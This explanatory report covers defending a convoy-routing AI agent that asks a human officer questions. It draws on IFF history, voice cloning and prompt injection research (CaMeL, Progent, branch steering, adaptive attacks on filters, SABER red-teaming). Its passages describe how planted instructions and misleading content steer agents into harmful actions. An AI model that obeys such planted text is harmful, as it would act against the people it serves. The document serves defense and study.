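Early IFF sets, which were meant to protect bombers from their own side, replied to anyone who sent the right kind of signal. In January 1944, decrypted German messages showed that German forces were interrogating the sets on British and American bombers and tracking the bombers at twice the normal range of radar. The range was longer because a reply from a transmitter is much stronger than a radar echo. Some experts wanted to abandon IFF, because even one pilot in a formation of hundreds might ignore orders and leave it on over enemy territory.

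Later systems check the challenge before they reply. Mark XII encrypts its 32-bit challenges and uses a new one for every signal, typically 250 times a second. An enemy can still record valid challenges and replay them, which is one reason the beam is narrow.

If the convoy's radios answered every challenge, an enemy could send challenges and locate the trucks from their replies. An enemy could also pose as a truck and collect replies to use later if the duty officer used the DRYAD sheet to answer every challenge. Both ends should therefore check the code on an incoming challenge and stay silent if it is wrong. But a genuine truck with yesterday's key also gets no reply, and its agent can't tell this from jamming.

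### What the agent's questions give away

A question from the agent can show the enemy where the trucks are, which bridge the brigade plans to use, and what the brigade doesn't know about that bridge. Encryption hides only the words of the question, and the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (2020) warns that the volume of transmissions can reveal an operation even when the communications are secure. Changing a truck's call sign may not hide it either, since *Electronic and Information Warfare* notes that receivers can often recognize an individual transmitter by small peculiarities in its signal.

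An enemy can also interrogate the convoy, much as German forces interrogated the bombers, by staging ambiguous activity that prompts its agents to ask for clarification. Suppose the enemy stages activity at four bridges, an hour apart, and a truck transmits only after the third. Even without reading the message, the enemy can infer that the convoy is probably heading for the third bridge. An agent that asks only when the answer would change its next action saves the duty officer's time, but it also makes the probing more accurate, because it doesn't ask about bridges the convoy doesn't need.

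Short coded questions reduce the agent's risk of being located. The U.S. Army says that brevity codes, which replace a long phrase with a short one, provide no security by themselves, so the agent still has to encrypt them. The agent should also make every message the same length, or the enemy may be able to tell a routine report from a question.

The agent can hide what prompted a question by holding the question until a scheduled transmission and sending a dummy message when it has nothing to ask. If the times are fixed, though, the enemy can predict when to listen and when to jam. For a similar reason, the Army advises against hourly radio checks and daily reports at set times, and recommends a random schedule. In the table below, the agent transmits three times an hour on average, and the ten trucks stand still while it waits to ask. As in the earlier example, acting on a wrong reading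 loses 100 truck-hours and halting for an answer loses 5.

| When the agent transmits | Average wait before asking | Total loss from asking | Ask only if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it has a question | None | 5 truck-hours | 0.05 |
| Every 20 minutes exactly | 10 minutes | 6.7 truck-hours | 0.067 |
| At a random moment in each 20-minute block | 11.7 minutes | 6.9 truck-hours | 0.069 |
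| At completely random times | 20 minutes | 8.3 truck-hours | 0.083 |

Sending at a random moment in each block is nearly as quick as sending at a fixed time and much harder to predict. But every dummy message gives the enemy another chance to locate the truck. The schedule makes sense if the enemy can already see the convoy and is trying to learn its route, but a convoy that the enemy hasn't found should keep radio silence.

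Challenge and reply can't be used under radio silence. The Army tells operators not to break silence even to answer a challenge, and has them use one-way authentication instead, in which the sender proves its identity without needing a reply. Headquarters can make silence easier to keep by broadcasting the state of every bridge in the area. With two bits for each of 20 bridges, a serial number and a 64-bit code, the message takes less than two seconds at 100 bits per second. The agent gets its answer without asking, and the enemy can't tell which bridge matters to the convoy. However, the information may be half an hour old, and the broadcast answers only questions that someone foresaw.

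Armies are still working out how to balance silence against the need to communicate. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* found that unclassified doctrine gave units little guidance on applying emission control and no example procedures.

### Who challenges whom

In traditional US radio procedure, the station that receives a call makes the first challenge. The caller is the one claiming an identity, and an impostor who could challenge first would collect replies. If the duty officer calls with an unexpected order to cross the river, the agent should therefore challenge the officer before acting. When the agent is the one asking, the exchange can go like this:

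1. The agent encrypts its question and adds a serial number, a nonce and a code.
2. The officer's terminal checks the code and serial number. If either is wrong, it sends nothing back and alerts the staff.
3. The officer reads the question, chooses an answer and enters a PIN. The terminal should never answer by itself, because an automatic reply is easier to relay.
4. The terminal sends the answer with a code that covers the names, the nonce, the question and the answer.
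5. The agent checks the code and acts only if it is right.

A check can fail without an enemy being involved, for example because a key has expired or someone mistyped a PIN. *Electronic and Information Warfare* reports that incompatible IFF equipment contributed to a significant number of friendly-fire incidents between American and allied forces in Iraq. The agent should therefore try again with a new nonce. With DRYAD, a second try gives an impostor another 1 in 25 chance, so the driver should require two correct replies in a row from then on. With a 64-bit code, the extra chance is negligible.

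If the second try also fails, the agent should switch to a channel with different keys, report both failures there, and follow its fallback rule until it gets a valid answer. It should not ask on the suspect channel whether that channel is safe, which would repeat the OpenClaw agents' mistake. It also should not accept a weaker check, such as a familiar voice, because an enemy could force that change by jamming.

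### Cloned voices and personal questions

Imitating a voice used to take a good mimic. An early edition of *Electronic and Information Warfare* described equipment that cut up an enemy air controller's recorded commands and spliced the sounds into false ones. AI programs can now clone a voice from recordings. In June 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Military of Ukraine*, Russian Telegram channels circulated what was reportedly AI-generated audio of the Ukrainian commander Andrii Biletskyi. That audio was propaganda, but anyone who can make it can probably also fake a radio order.

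People are poor at spotting such voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips and only 64.1% of the real ones, compared with 72.9% and 72.7% in a similar 2021 study. People had become only slightly worse at catching fakes but much more likely to reject genuine speech.

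For a brigade, rejecting genuine calls could be a bigger problem than accepting fake ones. If 10 of every 1,000 calls were fake and drivers judged them as the players did, they would accept about 3 of the fakes and reject about 355 genuine calls. Half the clips the players heard were fake. Real drivers would hear a far smaller share of fakes, so they would probably trust more calls, both genuine and fake. Knowing the duty officer's voice might also help them, but radio noise would make the calls harder to judge.

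Clones of particular people are also convincing. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), which tested clones of more than 200 speakers, listeners took the clone and the original for the same person in about 80% of trials and correctly recognized a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a small study of scam calls, 22 people were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those calls used generic voices, so the result is weak evidence about how well people recognize a colleague.

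Training helps a little. The accuracy of Müller and Choong's players rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then leveled off. Software did better, at 94.5%, but such software often does badly on voices from programs it wasn't trained on, and an enemy can choose one of those programs.

Personal questions are no better, because anything the duty officer's friends know, such as a hometown or a first car, may also be in a leaked database or on social media. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, one participant described a scam that used personal details from data breaches to seem legitimate. Another participant's family agreed on code words after older people they knew received fake emergency calls in AI-generated voices. A secret code word is a better check than a personal fact, but only until somebody says it where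 the enemy can hear. A DRYAD sheet is in effect a list of several hundred single-use code words.

A driver who has lost the electronic link should therefore use the challenge-and-reply sheet, even if the voice is familiar. The sheet stops an enemy that has only a cloned voice, but cloning also makes the relay attack easier, because the enemy can imitate the driver when talking to the officer and the officer when talking to the driver. For something as serious as a river crossing, the driver should wait for an electronic code even if the voice sounds right and the letters match.

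## Limiting what an answer can change

Authentication lowers f, the chance that the agent acts on a false answer, but it does not help if the enemy has the duty officer's terminal or if an honest officer has passed on something the enemy planted. The brigade can also lower M, the loss from acting on a false answer, by building the agent so that an answer settles the question the agent asked and changes nothing else.

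If an agent asks whether a convoy may cross the northern bridge, the reply should determine only whether that convoy crosses or waits. It should not open another bridge, approve tomorrow's crossings or change where the agent sends its schedule. This follows the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, each part of a system has only the powers it needs for its job.

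### Fixed choices instead of free text

If the officer picks one of four listed answers, the reply carries two bits of information (log₂ 4). A free-text reply of 300 characters can carry up to 2,400 bits, enough for an extra instruction. An enemy that controls a two-bit reply can pick the wrong option, but it can't tell the agent to send the return route to a stranger. *L3M* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to an isolated model that reads bug reports from the public and may return only one word from a fixed menu of three. Each time the model reads a hostile report, the report can have at most about 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3), as long as the timing of the reply carries no information.

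*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on three civilian agents. In each agent, one model read the untrusted text but could not act. It could send the model that acted only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list.

| Agent | Attacks that succeed, free text | Attacks that succeed, fixed types | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, fixed types |
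|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The restriction did not reduce the agent's success rate when the useful information fitted a list, as meeting times do. Bug reports contain explanations that don't fit a list, and with those the agent succeeded about a third less often. Most questions about a bridge also suit a list, but some do not. Suppose the engineers have found that the bridge will hold only one truck at a time, and the agent offers "cross", "wait", "use the southern bridge" and "return to depot". None of these is right, and a hurried officer may pick "cross".

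A fifth option, "none of these", means no one has to pick a wrong answer when the right one is missing. If someone chooses it, the agent should hold and offer a new list, or wait for a new order from the commander. It should not open a free-text box, because an enemy could choose "none of these" to get one. Planners should write the lists before the operation where they can, because an agent that writes them from its own observations might leave out the right answer if an enemy has manipulated those observations.

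Fixed choices don't stop deception, as Jacob and colleagues acknowledge. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the resulting attack as branch steering: the attacker adds no new instruction but misleads the agent into taking a harmful path that its plan already allows. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tried 74 such attacks on agents that operate websites. Committing to a plan before reading anything untrusted gave an agent almost no protection. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against an agent that did so and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary one.

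Zingrillo and colleagues then limited the sites, operations and values each branch could use. None of the 199 attacks in their full test set succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. These limits work when the harm lies in a detail, such as a payment to the wrong account, but they don't check whether the condition for taking a branch is true. If the enemy mined the northern bridge and persuaded the officer that it was clear, a "cross" branch limited to that bridge would still send trucks onto it.

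### One question, one action, one time

European rules in force since September 2019 require banks to make the code that authorizes an online payment specific to the amount and the payee. The bank must show the customer both, and the code stops working if either changes. When a customer approves a batch, the code must match the total and the listed payees.

The convoy's codes already cover the question and a nonce. They should also cover the exact action, such as "convoy 4, up to ten trucks, northern bridge, 14:00 to 14:30, once". A "go" for several bridges should list each one.

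Approving the use of a tool is a much weaker defense than approving a specific action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes an email agent that needs its user's approval before each message. If the approval covers any one use of the "send" tool, a planted instruction can use it first to send private data, and the reply that the user approved never goes out. In the convoy, the enemy's instruction would dispatch the wrong trucks and use up the permission meant for the right ones. If the approval covers the exact message, every approved message goes out and nothing else does. Dongol proved this with software that checks each step of the proof.

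The proof assumes that the model doesn't obey planted instructions forever, and someone who can time the messages may still learn a little about the private data. Dongol's framework also covers only information leaks, not attacks that trick an agent into doing harm without leaking anything. The framework supports tying approvals to exact actions, but it doesn't prove that a convoy is safe.

Experiments support this. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can have a document signed only if the document's digital fingerprint matches one that a person registered beforehand. With this and several other checks, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 18.1% to zero in 144 trials. One of the other checks was a language model that judged whether each request fitted the user's intent, but it approved a substitute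 document with a plausible name in all 60 trials. The protection therefore came from the exact match, and the system had to ask a person when nobody had registered a document in advance.

Exact approvals lapse when circumstances change. If a convoy misses its approved half-hour window, the agent has to ask again. If one approval in five lapses and causes one more question, the duty officer's 12 questions an hour become 14.4, and the average time to an answer rises from 7.5 minutes to almost 11. Approving a range, such as "up to ten trucks", avoids another question if a truck breaks down.

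An exact approval also doesn't protect against a person approving the wrong thing. Since banks tightened their codes, many thieves have talked customers into approving the payments themselves.

### Read-back

Reading an order back to its sender catches mistakes that a code can't. If the officer meant "wait" but pressed "cross", the code will still be valid. The agent should read back the action it is about to take rather than the option's letter, because the officer is more likely to notice a mistake in "convoy 4 crossing the northern bridge at 14:10" than in "option A".

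If the agent waits for the officer to confirm the read-back, four messages have to get through instead of two. If each has a 70% chance of arriving, the chance that the whole exchange succeeds falls from 49% to 24%. The extra transmissions also make the trucks easier to locate. The agent could instead go ahead unless someone objects, but then an enemy could jam the objection. It should therefore treat silence as consent only for steps the convoy can reverse.

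When the agent reads back a false answer, an enemy posing as the officer will confirm it. The read-back exposes the false answer only if the real officer hears it, for example on a second radio.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Some defenses against prompt injection are designed to recognize planted instructions or to train the model to ignore them. These often appear very effective until an attacker adapts to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

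*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information. The attacker saw only whether its earlier attempts had worked, and had six rounds to improve them. Against agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, a fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time when a filter called PIGuard was in place, and the improved attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless material they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, obeyed the fixed attack only 0.3% of the time with no defense.

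But even a low success rate may not be enough protection against a patient enemy. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes kept growing in proportion to attempts. At 0.5%, an enemy who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The other family of defenses puts the controls outside the model. In CaMeL, the best-known design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't take actions, reads the untrusted material and fills in the values the plan needs. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any action that breaks its rules. A simpler system, Progent, checks every action against a list of permissions.

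According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of test tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defenses they tested, but also the most damaging to ordinary work on four of five models. Progent's developers reported that it cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, but Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker raised the rate to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells agent-security tools, tested Progent on a small model. They found that a handmade adaptive attack did no better than a standard one, but that Progent cut completed tasks from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

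Controls outside the model are therefore the better choice for a brigade, though there is still little evidence that they withstand a determined attacker. They also have three limits that matter for an agent that asks questions.

Some tasks depend on a value that appears only in untrusted material. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a protected agent failed to send $100 to a shop because the account number appeared only on an untrusted page, while the unprotected agent sent the money. A protected convoy agent would have the same trouble with a river crossing that only villagers had reported.

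The controls also depend on correct labels. Most designs trust whatever the user types, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text, the labels are wrong from the start. This happens when the officer copies a planted log entry into a reply. Fixed choices prevent this because the officer can't paste text into the answer.

Open-ended orders are the hardest to protect. When a user left the choice of action entirely to outside content, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for more precise requests. Asking can therefore help, because an authenticated answer can turn an open order into a precise one. Zingrillo and colleagues' system does this by asking for a missing security-critical value before it reads anything untrusted, and it trusts the answer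 for that request only. The convoy agent can do the same at the depot, but many of its questions will arise on the road, after the enemy has influenced what it sees.

For those, the agent can at least give up dangerous tools before it reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that, under the framework's assumptions, information stays safe if the agent loses every tool a planted instruction could misuse before it first reads such text, and never gets them back during that task. Losing them even one step later leaves a gap. The convoy agent could give up its power to change addresses or routes this way, but not its power to dispatch trucks.

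### A second channel for irreversible steps

A crossing is hard to undo, so the brigade can require a second approval for it. Suppose an enemy has a 0.05 chance of deceiving any one approver. If the duty officer and an engineer at the bridge must both approve, and their errors are independent, the enemy's chance of success is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 attempts on average.

Few pairs of channels are fully independent. One captured radio defeats both channels if they use the same key, and one planted log entry can mislead both people if they read the same log. Let g be the chance of such a shared failure, and q the chance that each channel fails independently when there is none. Each channel still fails with chance g + (1 − g)q = 0.05, and both fail with chance g + (1 − g)q².

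| Share of each channel's failures that come from a shared cause | Chance that both fail | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 400 attempts |
| One fifth | 0.012 | 86 attempts |
| Half | 0.026 | 39 attempts |
| Four fifths | 0.040 | 25 attempts |
| All | 0.05 | 20 attempts |

Even if only a fifth of failures have a shared cause, the enemy succeeds more than four times as often as you would expect from multiplying the failure rates. So the brigade gains more from an engineer who walks onto the bridge than from a second officer at the next desk, even a more senior one.

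The second check also takes time. If it holds ten trucks for 15 minutes, 2.5 truck-hours are lost. In the earlier example, f was still 0.005 after a perfect check of the sender, so a second channel can save at most 0.005 × M. That is more than the time lost only if M is above 500 truck-hours. A wrong turn on a safe road wastes far less than that, but a crossing justifies the wait because losing ten trucks for a week would mean losing 1,680 truck-hours.

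### The convoy with all four measures in place

Before the convoy leaves, planners list the answers the officer can choose from when the agent asks about a bridge. The trucks drive to the wood short of the river and halt. The agent's drone has seen fresh digging, so the agent asks whether convoy 4 should cross the northern bridge between 14:00 and 14:30. The officer picks "cross" and enters a PIN, and the terminal attaches a code that covers the answer, convoy, bridge and time. An ordinary program in the lead truck checks the code and unlocks one dispatch of up to ten trucks over that bridge. The trucks still wait until the engineer has inspected the bridge and approved the crossing with a separate key over a different radio.

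| Enemy | What still works |
|---|---|
| Observation-only | Staging doubts that halt the trucks; misleading the officer and the engineer together |
| Link | Everything above, and jamming either radio so that the trucks stay in the wood |
| Key-holding, with the officer's terminal | Everything above, and answering "wait" to every question or sending trucks on a detour |
| Key-holding, with both keys | Everything above, and sending one convoy at a time across a mined bridge |

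The measures do little to stop any of the three kinds of enemy from delaying the convoy, and the engineer's check gives them a second link to jam. The measures mainly guard against a false crossing, which now requires the enemy to fool two people who looked at different things, or to hold two keys.

An enemy with the officer's terminal still has a 0.05 chance of fooling the engineer each time. If nobody notices the terminal's loss, the enemy has a better than even chance of causing at least one false crossing in 14 attempts. The enemy can also use the options that need no second approval. A detour that looks reversible on a map may lead past an ambush, so planners have to consider the enemy when deciding which options are harmless. Repeated "wait" answers are harder to spot because they look like ordinary caution. The agent could report to the brigade commander on another channel after two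 in a row.

### Testing the whole

A defense may do well on one measure by doing worse on another. Dongol notes that a monitor that blocks every action is perfectly secure by the framework's definition. The brigade therefore needs several measures from the same trials.

| Measure | How to take it | How a bad design could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Halts per day caused by the test attacker | Subtract the halts on similar days without an attacker | By driving past real dangers |
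| Time to a trusted answer | Count the share of answers that arrive within 30 minutes under a set load and level of jamming | By having an officer who approves without reading |
| False answers accepted | Send forged, replayed and relayed answers, and plant entries in the log | By rejecting almost everything |
| True answers rejected | Include late messages, mistyped PINs and keys that have just expired | By accepting almost everything |

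Some test days should include real hazards that the agent should ask about. Otherwise, an agent that never asks will score well on the first measure. Narisetty and colleagues also propose recording how often a system asks a person for approval, since each request adds to that person's fatigue and gives an attacker another chance.

The test attackers should match the three kinds of enemy. One team gets only vehicles, a drone and a way to file false reports, a second also gets radios, and a third gets a working terminal. They should know how the defenses work and have time to adapt, because many civilian defenses looked better than they were when tested against fixed attacks. The trials also need to last for weeks, since testing a fresh officer on the first day won't show how two weeks of false alarms affect that officer.

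Rare failures take many trials to measure. If a system accepts no false answers in n independent trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Zingrillo and colleagues found no failures in 199 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones they tried. The brigade can run thousands of forged messages through software overnight, but it can't test an officer's judgment on 3,000 bridges.

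### What SABER and other military tests have published

The most relevant military effort is SABER, a DARPA project to assess how well battlefield AI withstands attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals, describes a 24-month program with two nine-month exercises. In one, a test team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the other, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. The team starts without passwords or copies of the models, and may use physical objects, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team must consider several sensors at once, such as a vehicle's cameras and laser scanner.

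DARPA scores the attackers with the formula

ARTE = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights. If all three weights are 1/3, and an attack with T and C both at 0.2 halves the vehicle's speed, the score is 1/0.3, or 3.3. DARPA wants scores to rise 40% above the starting level by the ninth month of each exercise. To raise this example score by 40% with the same time and cost, the attackers would have to slow the vehicle to about a quarter of its normal speed.

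A brigade could measure how much effort an attacker needs to cause halts. Six halts in a day is a much worse result if one drone operator caused them in an hour than if a whole company needed all day to cause them.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million SABER contract. If the 24 months began that month, the vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise ends in November 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

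Other published military tests are less relevant to the convoy. In January 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office reported that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models for military medicine and found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Those models answered people's questions and didn't act in the field.

SABER's slowed vehicle is the closest parallel to a convoy that an enemy keeps stopping. But the program focuses on AI that interprets sensor data and excludes generative models, the kind of AI that would write the convoy agent's questions. Its published measures don't cover how long a person takes to answer or whether the answer is genuine.
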